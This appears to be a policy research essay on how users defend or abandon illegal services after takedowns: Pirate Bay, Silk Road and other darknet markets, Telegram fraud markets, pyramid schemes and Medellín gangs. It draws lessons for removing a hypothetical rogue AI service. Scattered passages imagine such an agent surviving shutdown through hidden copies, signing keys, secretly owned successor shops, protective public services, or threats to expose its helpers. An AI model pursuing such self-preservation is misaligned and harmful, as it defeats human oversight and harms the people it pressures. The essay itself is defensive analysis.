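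The result also varied with the size of the release. Films that opened on the most screens gained relative to medium-sized releases, and films that opened on the fewest lost. Peukert and colleagues suggest that people who watch a small film illegally recommend it to others, who then pay to see it, whereas a blockbuster can rely on advertising. If so, closing an illegal service can hurt some of the businesses the closure was meant to protect. A rogue AI service might similarly benefit people who never use it, such as a printer who gets more work because cheap translation lets shops sell more products.

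The clearest evidence on where users went comes from Germany. On 8 June 2011 police seized kino.to, a site that linked to films and television programmes on other servers. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) tracked the web browsing of 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and the UK throughout that year. About 17% of the German sample had visited kino.to, and the site had 79% of the German market for unlicensed streaming.

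| Group in Germany | Change in visits to piracy sites after the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Whole sample | Down 4.5% |
| People who had used kino.to | Down about 27% |
| People who had never used kino.to | Up 0.8% |
| People who had never used it but clicked on news about the shutdown | Up about 35% |

After the raid on kino.to, its users cut their visits to piracy sites by only 27%. The drop should have been about 79% if nobody had switched sites, so other sites replaced roughly two thirds of the lost visits. Aguiar and colleagues found little sign that Germans turned to cinemas, DVDs or licensed online services. Six months later, movie2k.to, a new site called kinoX.to and a group of 17 smaller sites each had about a third of kino.to's old market, so the next raid would have had to hit several targets.

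The 35% rise among newspaper readers came mainly from articles that named alternative sites or suggested that viewers had no reason to fear prosecution. The rise was from a low base, since these readers had not used the dominant site. Still, officials who announced the removal of a rogue AI service could also advertise its competitors. Publicity can also deter people. In German surveys that Peukert and colleagues cite, the share of people who thought it was legal to watch films through link sites fell from 24% in 2010 to 12% in 2012. Kino.to and Megaupload were both shut down in that period, so the surveys cannot show which shutdown mattered more.

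### The Pirate Bay (2003 onwards)

A Swedish group that campaigned against copyright set up The Pirate Bay in 2003. The site indexed torrents, small files that tell a user's software how to collect a film in pieces from other users. It stored no films or songs itself. Press reports in 2009 put its audience at more than 20 million.

Swedish police raided The Pirate Bay's hosting company on 31 May 2006 and took the site's servers, along with machines belonging to unrelated businesses. Several hundred people demonstrated in Stockholm, and attackers knocked the police website offline. Swedish television then reported that the US government had pressed Sweden to act, so even people who cared little about file-sharing could object to foreign interference. The operators had the site running again within three days, at first from the Netherlands.

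The raid also gave the new Pirate Party its first burst of publicity. Rick Falkvinge had founded the party that January to campaign for looser copyright law and stronger privacy. Its membership grew from about 2,200 to more than 6,000 after the raid, but in the general election that September it won 0.63% of the vote, below the 4% it needed to enter parliament.

The criminal trial drew a much larger response. On 17 April 2009 a Stockholm court sentenced four men to a year in prison each: three who ran The Pirate Bay and a businessman who had supported it. It also ordered them to pay 30 million kronor, then about $3.6 million. Within days Swedish radio reported that the judge belonged to associations that promoted copyright. An appeals court found that this had not made him biased, and later shortened most of the prison sentences and increased the damages.

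The Pirate Party grew from nearly 15,000 members before the verdict to more than 40,000 less than two weeks afterwards. On 7 June it won 7.1% of the Swedish vote in the European election, about 226,000 votes, and a seat in the European Parliament. It gained a second when a new treaty gave Sweden more seats.

The verdict was probably not the only cause. In 2008 Sweden passed a controversial law that let a government agency monitor communications crossing the country's borders. On 1 April 2009, less than three weeks before the verdict, another law made it easier for copyright owners to identify people who shared files. Voters who cared about privacy had reasons to support the party even if they never used The Pirate Bay.

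The support did not last. The party won 0.65% in the general election of September 2010, almost exactly its share in 2006, and many of its new members did not renew. In the 2014 European election it won 2.2% and lost both seats. European elections often suit small protest parties, and by 2010 the verdict was no longer news. Licensed music services such as Spotify had also begun to offer an easy alternative.

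Swedish governments did not legalise file-sharing or repeal the 2009 copyright law, though the law may have had a limited effect on users. Aguiar and colleagues cite research finding that new copyright laws in France and Sweden raised music sales by about 25%, but that the effect faded after six months.

The party had more lasting influence abroad. The German Pirates won 8.9% of the vote in Berlin's 2011 state election, and the Czech Pirates won 22 seats in their national parliament in 2017. By then these parties had wider programmes, and their voters were not necessarily defending a file-sharing site. Julia Reda, a German Pirate in the European Parliament, wrote the parliament's 2015 report on copyright reform, but in 2019 the parliament approved a copyright directive she had campaigned against.

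The Swedish party also helped The Pirate Bay directly. In May 2010 a German court order led the site's internet provider to cut it off, and the party began supplying the connection itself. It stopped in February 2013, when a group representing copyright owners threatened to sue, and pirate parties in Norway and Spain took over. An organised constituency had restored the site's connection, though this needed only a few people with suitable equipment and a willingness to take legal risks.

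The Pirate Bay became easy to copy in 2012, when it replaced torrent files with short links and a user showed that the whole index could fit into about 90 megabytes, less than a single film. When Swedish police raided the site again in December 2014, other people put up copies, and isoHunt, a rival site, released software that let anyone run one. Until the original returned at the end of January 2015, users could use the copies or other torrent sites.

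### Which attacks led to backlash, rescue or lasting change?

| Case | Backlash | Rescue | Lasting change in law or politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | Evasion by users and a campaign led by the company | Small volunteer servers | No law in users' favour |
| Megaupload | Attacks on websites, Goodwin's court case and a party that won no seats | None; Dotcom opened a separate service, Mega, in 2013 | No law in users' favour; wider spying powers in New Zealand |
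| The Pirate Bay | Demonstrations, attacks on websites and a surge in party membership | Back in three days in 2006 and in under two months after the 2014 raid | Two European seats until 2014 and related parties abroad, but no looser copyright law in Sweden |
| SOPA | Mass protest, mostly in defence of lawful websites | Not needed, because no site had closed | Congress abandoned the bill |

The size of the backlash did not depend on how much users lost. Megaupload's users lost the whole service in four days, and its political defenders won 1.42% of the vote in one small country. The Pirate Bay was still online when tens of thousands of Swedes joined the Pirate Party. But those Swedes had an existing party to join and could vote for it in their own country seven weeks later. They also had defendants to sympathise with and a wider complaint about surveillance. An attack on a rogue AI service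 could provoke a similar reaction if it seemed unfair or threatened people's privacy, even among people who had never used the service.

Rescuing a service depended more on its technology and on a few determined people. Megaupload had about 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) of data on servers that the authorities could seize, too much for anyone to restore from a laptop. The Pirate Bay's operators could move a small index to another country, and later almost anyone could copy it. An advanced AI model would fall between the two. Its files could fit on a few ordinary disks, so one supporter could keep a copy, but running it for many customers would take expensive computers that are harder to hide.

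Backlash was better at stopping a new law than at saving a service. SOPA needed votes in Congress, so its opponents could act before anything closed. Police and prosecutors attacked Megaupload and The Pirate Bay under existing laws, and most users learned about it afterwards. If a government needed new legislation to remove a rogue AI service, the service's defenders would have time to organise, but a government that could use an existing court order might finish before most customers knew the service was rogue.

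Removing a rogue AI service may be harder than stopping file-sharing in one respect. The record companies and film studios were rich, organised and sure that they were losing money, so officials had powerful allies from the start. The people at risk from a rogue AI might have no such group to speak for them. On the other hand, file-sharers could tell themselves that they were only hurting big companies, whereas users of a dangerous AI would be among the people at risk. Their neighbours would also have more reason to object to them than anyone had to object to file-sharers.

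## Are darknet market users loyal to a market or only to the supply?

A darknet market is a website, reachable only through anonymising software such as Tor, where independent vendors sell mostly illegal drugs. Napster's users replaced it within six months, but they had no money on deposit there and did not have to trust a stranger, so they had less to lose by moving than darknet market users do. If darknet market users nevertheless move as easily, a rogue AI service could not count on its customers to defend it merely because they had learned to trust it.

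Silk Road, the first such market, opened in early 2011. Ross Ulbricht, a physics graduate from Texas, founded it and ran it under the name Dread Pirate Roberts. The FBI estimated that vendors had sold about $200 million worth of goods there by October 2013, as Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) report in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*

### How a market holds its users

When a buyer on Silk Road paid in bitcoin, the site's operators held the money in escrow until the buyer confirmed that the drugs had arrived, and they settled any dispute. The buyer then rated the vendor, and later buyers used the ratings to choose whom to trust. Users relied on escrow and ratings because they could not take a bad deal to court.

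Escrow and ratings gave people reasons to stay with a market. If the site vanished, buyers and vendors lost whatever money was in escrow. A vendor with a thousand good ratings also risked starting again from nothing on another market. Vendors could reduce that risk with PGP, an encryption system in which each user has a public key and a matching secret key. A vendor signs a message with the secret key, and customers who know the public key can check that the same person is now selling elsewhere.

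In June 2025, an operation led by Germany's federal criminal police closed Archetyp, a drug market with more than half a million active users. According to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, its vendors reappeared on other markets within hours and used signed messages to carry over their reputations. Their regular customers could therefore be loyal to a vendor without being loyal to Archetyp.

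Silk Road also had a forum, where users swapped advice about doses, deliveries and vendors. Ulbricht used it to argue that drug prohibition was state violence and that Silk Road let people trade freely in spite of it. He also ran a book club for libertarian writing. Users who agreed with him had a reason to value Silk Road besides its prices.

### Where buyers and vendors went

The FBI arrested Ulbricht on 1 October 2013 and shut Silk Road the next day. Within six weeks, the number of dealers had doubled on a rival market, Black Market Reloaded, and more than quadrupled on another, Sheep Marketplace, according to research that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni cite.

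Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied Operation Onymous, in which police from the United States and 16 European countries arrested 17 people and closed several markets on 5 November 2014. The closed markets included Cloud Nine, Hydra and Silk Road 2.0, the last run by former Silk Road moderators. Agora and Evolution, two of the three largest markets, survived. The study compared these five markets over the 41 weeks up to the operation and the 21 weeks after it. It matched dealers with identical or nearly identical names and checked how many were still selling on Agora or Evolution.

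| Where the dealer sold before the operation | Still selling after 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on Agora or Evolution | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 88% | 89% |

Most dealers who already had a shop on a surviving market kept selling. Almost all of those who had sold only on the closed markets disappeared, at least under names that anyone could match to their old ones. Some may have chosen new names, joined smaller markets or gone back to selling in person.

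Buyers still found what they wanted. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, who used the number of customer reviews to estimate sales, found that reviews fell until the end of December and then rebounded. About two months after the raids, sales seemed to be twice as high as before, and prices had hardly changed. Buyers concentrated their orders on fewer dealers, presumably ones they trusted, but the trade grew even though most of the dealers from three closed markets had gone.

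This is good evidence that buyers were not attached to the closed markets, but weaker evidence of how well the raids worked. Sales had been rising before November 2014 and might have risen further without police action. The data also came from an independent researcher's copies of unreliable websites, and those copies captured only part of each market and missed some weeks. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni judged the data too patchy for the usual statistical tests, so they relied on long-term trends.

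ElBahrawy and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, found a similar pattern over a longer period. They examined bitcoin payments on 31 large markets and followed users through unexpected closures between 2013 and 2019. Total trade fell only temporarily after each closure. The busiest users moved quickly, while those who dropped out had mostly traded little. About two thirds of the users who moved chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade.

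Buyers and vendors have good reason to follow each other to a new market, even if they feel no attachment to it. But vendors move at different speeds. Waldner and Moeller, in *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, studied the closure of Flugsvamp 3.0, a Swedish market. They point out that a popular vendor loses more income by waiting, whereas a less popular one can wait to see where others go.

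Punishing a founder did not scare customers away either. *We Know Where You Are, What You Are Doing* (Ladegaard, 2017) uses ten months of daily sales data from two large markets, spanning Ulbricht's conviction in February 2015 and his life sentence that May. Trade rose after both events and after heavy press coverage of police work. On Agora, sales to American customers rose from $40,000 to more than $100,000 a day after the sentence, according to IBTimes UK's *Dark web drug sales doubled after Silk Road creator received life sentence*.

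Some of those buyers may have been showing defiance, but there are more ordinary explanations. People learned from news reports that they could buy drugs online, and Agora may still have been gaining customers from Evolution, which had closed in March.

### The month when police ran Hansa

In June 2017 Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa, then one of the largest darknet markets, and kept it open. On 4 July the FBI took down AlphaBay, the biggest. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) explains that the two forces planned this order because they expected AlphaBay's users to move to Hansa. Thousands did, and the police recorded their passwords and messages and collected the delivery addresses of buyers who had not encrypted them. On 20 July they closed Hansa and announced that they had been running it.

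The trap worked because AlphaBay's users were willing to go to another market. It also made them doubt the signs of trust that normally help people switch. A familiar site with good reviews could be run by police, and an officer who had taken over a vendor's account might be replying as the vendor.

Many vendors moved to Dream Market, the largest surviving market, and 54% of those who came from AlphaBay or Hansa kept the same user name and PGP key, according to The Next Web (2017). Van Wegberg told the site that many more vendors arrived with no visible history after the police revealed that they had been running Hansa. Starting afresh made vendors harder to trace, but they lost the ratings that had brought in customers. Chua (2021) found that the police impersonation on Hansa reduced trust on Dream Market, while the ordinary takedown of AlphaBay did not.

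Officials could try something similar with a rogue AI service by quietly taking over its website and payment accounts before telling its customers. They would learn who the customers were, and the customers would have reason to suspect the next cheap service. But the Dutch police had to let drug sales continue for a month, and officials who kept a dangerous agent running as bait would also prolong the danger. They would do better to stop the agent and answer its customers themselves.

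### Did users believe in Silk Road?

Some users seem to have been loyal to Silk Road itself, not only to the drugs sold there. For *Constructive activism in the dark web* (2016), Maddox, Barratt and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had bought drugs on the site, shortly before and after its closure. For them Silk Road was also a place where they could talk openly about drug use and experience a freedom that the law denied them. Maddox and colleagues call this "constructive activism", because users were building the world they wanted instead of asking a government for it. The sample is small, and people willing to give an interview about Silk Road may have cared about it more than most. Users also had to hide their identities, which made it hard to campaign in public.

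Munksgaard and Demant (2016), in *Mixing politics and crime*, looked for the same beliefs in forum posts from several markets between 2011 and 2015, using software that groups posts by words that often occur together. Most of the talk was about shipping, products and reviews, but one group expressed a libertarian belief in the right to be left alone. Its share grew until Silk Road closed in October 2013 and then declined. Sales in later markets grew without it, so shared politics may have helped Silk Road gain trust but was less necessary for its successors.

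The Silk Road name kept some value after the original market closed. Silk Road 2.0 opened about five weeks later, and by the time of Operation Onymous it had the second-most listings of any market. In February 2014 its operators announced that thieves had taken about $2.7 million in bitcoin, and promised to repay users out of commissions. Many users stayed. They may have been loyal, but anyone waiting for a refund also had a financial reason to want the site to survive. Customers who had paid a rogue AI in advance might defend it for the same reason, at least until it had paid them back.

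An exit scam is a harsher test, because the operators close the market and keep the money in escrow. Evolution's operators did this in March 2015 and took roughly $12 million. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* counted vendor names across 39 markets and found 910 fewer after Evolution closed, compared with 627 after Operation Onymous. Evolution was the largest market at the time, so the bigger drop does not prove that exit scams deter vendors more than police action does.

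Users were furious at Evolution's operators, and some tried to identify them or trace the stolen bitcoin. They also recommended other markets to one another. Some wanted safer escrow, in which no single party could release the money. The theft made many users more careful about where they left their money, but buyers kept ordering drugs elsewhere.

The absence of street protests when police closed these markets is weak evidence that users felt no loyalty to them, since a buyer who demonstrated might be confessing to a crime. Anonymous posts and payments are better evidence because users could make them with less fear. They suggest that users cared most about whether the drugs arrived.

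### The campaign to free Ross Ulbricht

Support for Ulbricht outlasted support for Silk Road. After a judge sentenced him to life in prison without parole in 2015, his mother, Lyn Ulbricht, led a campaign called Free Ross. It argued that the sentence was far too harsh for a first-time offender with no conviction for violence, and its petition gathered more than 600,000 signatures. Supporters included libertarians, opponents of long drug sentences and people who admired Ulbricht's role in the early history of bitcoin. Many had probably never bought anything on Silk Road.

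In May 2024 Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, spoke at the Libertarian Party's national convention, where audience members held up "Free Ross" signs. He promised to commute Ulbricht's sentence on his first day in office. On 21 January 2025, a day after his inauguration, Trump gave Ulbricht a full pardon. He said he did it to honour Ulbricht's mother and the libertarian movement, which had supported him strongly.

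The campaign succeeded as client politics in Wilson's sense. A small group wanted the pardon badly and could offer votes in return, and few other voters cared enough to punish Trump for granting it. Unlike the buyers on a closed drug market, the group also had a named prisoner and a mother who could speak for him.

But the pardon came more than 11 years after the FBI had shut Silk Road, and it did not bring the market back. The campaign demanded Ulbricht's release, which officials could grant without allowing anyone to sell drugs. If a rogue AI agent were deleted and its human founder imprisoned, a similar campaign might free the founder without restoring the agent. If investigators had kept a copy of the agent as evidence, however, supporters could ask a later government to release it.

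### The Telegram guarantee markets

The most recent test involves guarantee markets, which handle far more money than Silk Road did. These are networks of Chinese-language chat groups, mostly on the messaging app Telegram, that serve online fraudsters. Merchants sell stolen personal data, fake investment websites and money-laundering services. Each merchant leaves a deposit with the market's operators, who can use it to compensate a cheated customer. An administrator supervises each deal while the payment is in escrow. Customers pay in USDT, a dollar-pegged digital currency issued by the company Tether.

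RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* (2026), by Tom Robinson of the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, describes how one market after another took over the trade.

| Market | Estimated transactions | What stopped it | Where the trade went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee, later Haowang | At least $31 billion | Telegram banned its channels in May 2025 | Tudou and Xinbi |
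| Tudou Guarantee | $14.6 billion | It closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police | Largely Xinbi |
| Xinbi Guarantee | At least $24 billion | US sanctions and seizures in September 2026 | Not yet clear |

Telegram acted against Huione shortly after FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, accused Huione's parent group of laundering money. By late June 2025, Tudou's users had more than doubled and it was receiving as much in payments as Huione had before, according to Elliptic figures reported in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*.

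This was only partly a change of supplier. Huione had bought 30% of Tudou in December 2024, as The Hacker News (2026) reports, so Huione's owners could profit from merchants who moved there. Huione's payment business also processed 50% more money after the ban, probably because Tudou's merchants used it too, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*. The payment business's volume later settled at about 10% above the old level. Similarly, closing one shop that a rogue AI ran under its own name might send customers to another that it secretly owned.

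TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* describes how Huione's operators tried to move their customers to a different messaging app, ChatMe, but few followed. Huione's trade fell by nearly 100%. Telegram had banned both Huione and Xinbi, but Xinbi's operators rebuilt its channels there under the old names, and its daily incoming payments nearly doubled between 12 May and 22 December 2025. Customers seem to have preferred a rival on a familiar app to their old market on a new one.

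Tudou then lost its customers quickly. Cambodian authorities arrested Chen Zhi, the chairman of a business group linked to the market, on 6 January 2026, and activity collapsed from the next day, according to American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down*. Flare's *The Tudou Succession* found that much of the demand went to Xinbi and that successors bought valuable parts of the old business. Tudou's main channel stayed online as an abandoned chat room full of advertisements.

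Telegram was the users' most useful defender. When asked why it had not closed Xinbi's new channels, the company said it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee markets because they gave Chinese users a way around limits on moving money abroad. Robinson disputes this because he considers Xinbi almost entirely devoted to helping scams. But a company that hosts a rogue AI service could similarly defend it by pointing to the service's sympathetic users, who would not need to organise or even know that the company was speaking for them.

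On 9 September 2026 the US government sanctioned Xinbi and seized 52 digital wallets holding $52.8 million. A court also authorised the seizure of the market's Telegram channels. Reddick (2026) reports in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* that more than 4,600 vendors were using the platform the week before. Xinbi's administrators condemned Tether for freezing the money and said they would switch to a digital currency that is harder to seize. Robinson expected them to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make that very difficult.

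Infosecurity Magazine's *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee* reports that Xinbi appeared to be offline after the seizures. It also reports Elliptic's argument that merchants would now fear losing their money at any time. Users of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions against it in court, but Xinbi's customers would find it awkward to do the same because they might have to explain what they had been buying.

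It is too early to say whether Xinbi's trade has moved elsewhere or shrunk. Robinson wrote earlier in 2026 that dozens of similar markets were ready to replace it. His firm and TRM Labs both sell tools for tracing such payments, and their estimates can differ a good deal. TRM Labs puts Xinbi's total transactions at more than $36 billion, about one and a half times the Treasury's figure. But both firms found that trade moved from Huione to its rivals.

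### What a successor would inherit

Most customers of a rogue AI service would probably behave like these buyers if they cared only about price and quality. They would give officials little trouble when one agent disappeared, but they would still want what it had sold. As an invented example, suppose investigators remove a rogue translator with 100,000 customers who each pay $5 a month. If 60,000 of them looked for another supplier, and two thirds of those chose the same one, the same share as among the darknet users who moved, that competitor would gain 40,000 customers and $200,000 a month in revenue without advertising.

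The effect of customers moving to a competitor depends on who the competitor is. Drug buyers had no lawful market to join, but shopkeepers could hire a licensed translator or use a commercial AI model, which would solve the problem. Customers are more likely to end up with another rogue agent if lawful suppliers charge far more or refuse the work, for example because it involves forging documents. Officials could therefore expect a takedown to achieve more where a tolerable legal substitute already exists.

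A darknet market needs little more than ordinary web software and a rented server. A replacement rogue agent might be harder to launch, unless a copy of the removed agent survives. The copy could keep the agent's secret PGP key and use it to prove to old customers that it was the same supplier, as Archetyp's vendors did. Investigators would then need to find the key as well as the servers, or persuade customers that a signature no longer showed who was answering them.

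Governments have started to plan for successors in financial cases. In June 2026 the US Treasury proposed extending its rule against Huione to a company called H-Pay and to "any successor entity" (*Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*). An order against a rogue AI could cover its copies and replacements in the same way. Officials would still have to find each one, but they wouldn't need to start a new legal case while customers were moving to it.

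## Do people defend schemes that pay them?

Buyers could order elsewhere when a drug market closed, but people with savings in a fraudulent investment scheme cannot switch as easily, because the scheme still owes them money. In Russia and Colombia, many investors publicly sided with the man who had taken their savings and blamed the government that arrested him.

These were pyramid schemes, which pay earlier investors with money from later ones. Suppose a scheme promises to double people's money in six months and has no other income. If it takes in $1 million at the start, it needs $2 million from new investors six months later, $4 million after a year and just over $1 billion after five years. It pays everybody in full until new money runs short. If a government closes the scheme before then, most investors lose savings that they would probably have lost anyway, but they have only seen the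 scheme pay in full until the government stopped it.

### MMM in Russia

Sergei Mavrodi sold shares in his company MMM to millions of Russians. MMM collapsed in July 1994 and wiped out the savings of an estimated 5 to 10 million people, according to The Moscow Times' *MMM's Mavrodi Voted Into Duma*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Firm Offers Public Huge Returns, But Government Calls it Illegal* reports that before the collapse, Mavrodi accused the finance ministry and the tax inspectorate of discriminating against him in a full-page newspaper advertisement. He also asked whether the anger of "robbed people" would lead to civil war.

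Police jailed Mavrodi for tax evasion in August. Investors picketed and went on hunger strike to support him, according to The Moscow Times' *Furious Investors Turn on Mavrodi*. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Russian Investors Get Burned* that the government refused to bail MMM out, so Mavrodi must have looked to investors like the only person who might repay them.

He then stood for the Duma, the lower house of parliament, which had to approve any arrest of its members. The authorities released him only after he collected enough signatures to run, according to The Moscow Times' *Mavrodi Wages War as State Blocks Party*. He promised to spend $10 million on local improvements. Asked on a television programme when shareholders would get their money, he replied that everything depended on the election.

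On 30 October Mavrodi won a district of 500,000 voters outside Moscow with nearly 27% of the vote on a 30% turnout, or about 40,000 votes. The local election commission counted 36,000 MMM shareholders there, about 7% of the electorate. At the average turnout, they would have given him only about 11,000 votes even if they had all voted for him. Either shareholders voted in unusually large numbers, or most of his supporters owned no shares and had other reasons to choose him. The Moscow Times editorial *Mavrodi Won but Russia Lost* attributed the result to people who hoped for a government bailout of MMM, but it assumed that 24% of the electorate held shares, more than three times the commission's figure.

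Two days after the vote, MMM reopened its offices and refused to buy back its old shares. Thousands of people had been waiting outside its headquarters, and some threw bottles and shouted "Thief!" The Moscow Times reported that this was the first time since the July collapse that investors had turned on Mavrodi instead of the state. They had defended him while he seemed likely to pay. Even after the refusal, some people queued to buy new tickets for 1,000 roubles each, which MMM promised to buy back a week later for 1,270.

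The Duma at first refused to approve Mavrodi's election, which left him a deputy without the right to speak or vote, according to The Moscow Times' *Duma Refuses to Approve Mavrodi*. Police arrested him again in 2003, and he was sentenced to four and a half years for fraud, the newspaper noted when it republished Liesman's *MMM's Sergei Mavrodi, Behind the Hype* (1994) after Mavrodi's death in 2018. His voters had helped him stay out of jail, but they did not get MMM to pay.

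### DMG in Colombia

DMG sold prepaid cards. Customers could spend the card's balance in DMG's shops and still get the full amount back after six months, or take a cash return of 50% to 300%. In *Ponzi Schemes and the Financial Sector*, Hofstetter, Mejía and colleagues (2018) used the liquidators' records to count about 380,000 DMG investors and matched many of them to a government welfare survey. Those who had invested only in DMG had put in $3,168 on average, about 30 times the average monthly income. The survey was older than many of the investments and left out most of the richest quarter of the population, but many people had clearly risked far more than they could easily replace.

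DMG was still operating when the Colombian government closed its 59 offices on 17 November 2008. Police arrested its founder, David Murcia Guzmán, in Panama two days later. *GOC Arrests Alleged Pyramid Ringleaders Amid Protest* (2008), a diplomatic cable from the US Embassy in Bogotá, reported that most low-income claimants seemed to blame the closure rather than the company for their losses. On 20 November police used tear gas on a crowd blocking a main road in Bogotá. People in DMG shirts had reportedly stirred up the crowd and urged investors not to claim compensation.

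Five days later, about 5,000 people gathered in Bogotá's central square. They chanted "No More Uribe" against President Álvaro Uribe and "Free David" in support of Murcia (Osava and Vieira, *Financial Scandal a Hurdle to Uribe's Re-election*, 2008). In Putumayo, the southern province where DMG began, protests left at least 15 people injured and more than 100 cars burned, according to US Embassy Bogotá's *Fallout from Pyramid Scheme Continues to Shake Colombia* (2008).

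Investors had some reason to think DMG was sound. One protester told Osava and Vieira that he had trusted it partly because it had paid its taxes for years and no clients had complained. He also planned to sue the state for failing to act against the company. US Embassy Bogotá's *Pyramid Schemes Swindle Thousands* (2008) recounts that a regulator had ordered DMG to shut down in September 2007, but the company successfully challenged the order and changed its name. Officials then hesitated to try again. Murcia told his supporters that the government was acting for the big banks and urged them to protest. This probably sounded plausible to people who could not afford a bank account.

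A rival scheme, DRFE, is a partial comparison. It collapsed on 12 November after its owner fled, and angry investors demonstrated outside the offices of several such firms. Two people died in the unrest. The protests fit the idea that people blame whoever stops the payments. But Hofstetter and colleagues write that crowds expressed support for the owners of both schemes, so investors may have been willing to defend even an owner who had fled.

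Because of the protests, two of Uribe's allies from the southern provinces withdrew their support for a referendum on letting him run for a third term, and a congressional committee voted the proposal down. Congress still approved a referendum the following year, but the Constitutional Court blocked it in 2010. Four provincial governors also asked for a fund to bail out investors.

DMG stayed closed. MercoPress' *Financial pyramids force Colombia into state of emergency* (2008) reports that the finance minister announced a plan to repay what investors had put in, without interest, starting with those who had invested least. More than 42,000 people had submitted claims by 28 November, despite the calls for a boycott. Customers of the two schemes eventually got back less than 5% of the average investment.

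### Albania in 1997

By 1996, Albania's pyramid schemes owed investors almost half of the country's annual output, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis, 2000). About two thirds of the population had invested (IMF, 2000). When the schemes collapsed, riots spread, the government fell and some 2,000 people died in what Jarvis calls a near civil war.

Investors had little left to defend. According to UnHerd, Sude, the founder of one scheme, told a crowd that she had been running "a pyramid game", that her company was bankrupt and that they should not ask for their money. Mavrodi and Murcia made no such admission while their supporters were marching.

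Albania's government was an obvious target because it had helped the schemes look respectable. Several schemes contributed to the ruling party's 1996 campaign and paid for advertisements on its candidates' posters. That November, as the schemes began to fail, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament accepted medals from VEFA, the largest scheme. The central bank governor had urged an investigation since September 1995, but the chief prosecutor decided that the new banking law did not apply to the companies. The government was also weak because many Albanians believed it had rigged the May 1996 election, so the schemes alone do not explain the violence.

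Investors were angry at Albania's politicians even though the politicians had left the schemes alone. Politicians who leave a rogue AI service alone could face similar anger. If ministers praised the service or a tax office accepted its payments, customers could later argue that the state had vouched for it.

### Gang rule in Medellín: support or fear?

Some criminal groups provide services to the people around them. Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, has about 350 small gangs called combos. They mainly sell drugs, but many also settle disputes, punish thieves and charge residents a weekly security fee. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 140 members of the city's criminal groups and a survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses.

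Several leaders told them that governing a neighbourhood protected the drug trade. Police had less reason to visit a quiet street, and a grateful neighbour might hide a gang member or warn him that officers were coming. If the leaders were right, a gang would have a reason to provide more services when the state came closer. Blattman and colleagues write the gang's return from a street block roughly like this:

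return = (p − c) × q + ρ × π

Here *q* is the amount of protection the gang supplies, *p* is its price and *c* is its cost. π is the most the gang could earn from drugs and other business on the block, and ρ is the share of this that it keeps. That share rises when the gang supplies more protection and falls when the state does. If π is zero, better policing takes away some of the gang's customers, so it supplies less protection. If π is large, the gang may respond to better policing by supplying more, to keep the police away from its drug sales.

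The study tested this using a 1987 reform that split Medellín's 6 districts into 16. Neighbouring blocks on opposite sides of a new border now depended on different police stations and municipal offices, and one block was often much further from its own. Over the next three decades the city almost tripled its police officers per resident, so the closer block was better placed to benefit. The study compared pairs of blocks near the new borders, assuming that nothing else changed abruptly there.

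Each 100 metres closer to the state's offices raised an index of gang services by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median difference in distance within a pair was about 400 metres, enough to raise the index by 0.076, or about 24% of its 0.32 average. State services rose by about 11%, though that increase could be due to chance. Gangs responded most strongly where the location favoured a profitable drug market, as the model predicts.

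The city also tried offering more services directly. In half of 80 chosen neighbourhoods, it increased its non-police street presence tenfold for two years, as Lessing, Blattman and colleagues describe in *State-building on the Margin*. Residents' opinion of the government improved where the state was already fairly strong. The programme failed where the state was weakest, mainly because officials struggled to deliver what they had promised. An earlier version of the gang study by Blattman, Duncan and colleagues found no decrease in gang rule.

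A rogue agent that earned most of its money from fraud might also run a cheap public service to protect itself, and spend more on it as investigators got closer. It might then keep the service running at a loss even if a government offered a good substitute.

It is less clear whether such services win loyalty. One gang member said of his neighbours that "the community goes out to defend you", but Blattman and colleagues found no evidence that gang services made residents more loyal. Near drug markets, residents on blocks closer to the state's offices trusted both the gang and the state less, even though the gang did more there. Gang services may still have prevented a larger loss of support.

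Only 46% of those surveyed agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the combo. The others were not necessarily supporters, since some feared what would replace it. About half of respondents also said that refusing to pay the weekly fee would lead to threats or assaults. Residents who tell the police nothing may therefore be grateful to the gang or frightened of it. Officials need to know which, because frightened residents may cooperate once the gang has gone, whereas grateful ones might help it to return. A rogue AI would have no gunmen of its own, but it could frighten workers by threatening to reveal that they had helped it break the law.

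### Small payments and quiet helpers

Bandwidth-sharing apps pay people to let strangers' internet traffic pass through their home connections, so that the traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. Some buyers use these connections to collect prices from shopping sites, and others use them to hide crimes. Suppose an app pays 10 cents a gigabyte and carries 50 gigabytes a month through one woman's connection. She earns $5 a month, so a shutdown of the app is hardly worth writing to her representative about. Complaining might also lead somebody to ask what had been passing through her connection.

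Money mules move stolen money through their own bank accounts and keep a cut. Some know what they are doing, while others think they have found a job processing payments. A mule's cut may be large enough that she would miss it if the network were shut down, but publicly defending the network would draw police attention to her own account. A mule who thought the job was real might feel more like a victim than a supporter.

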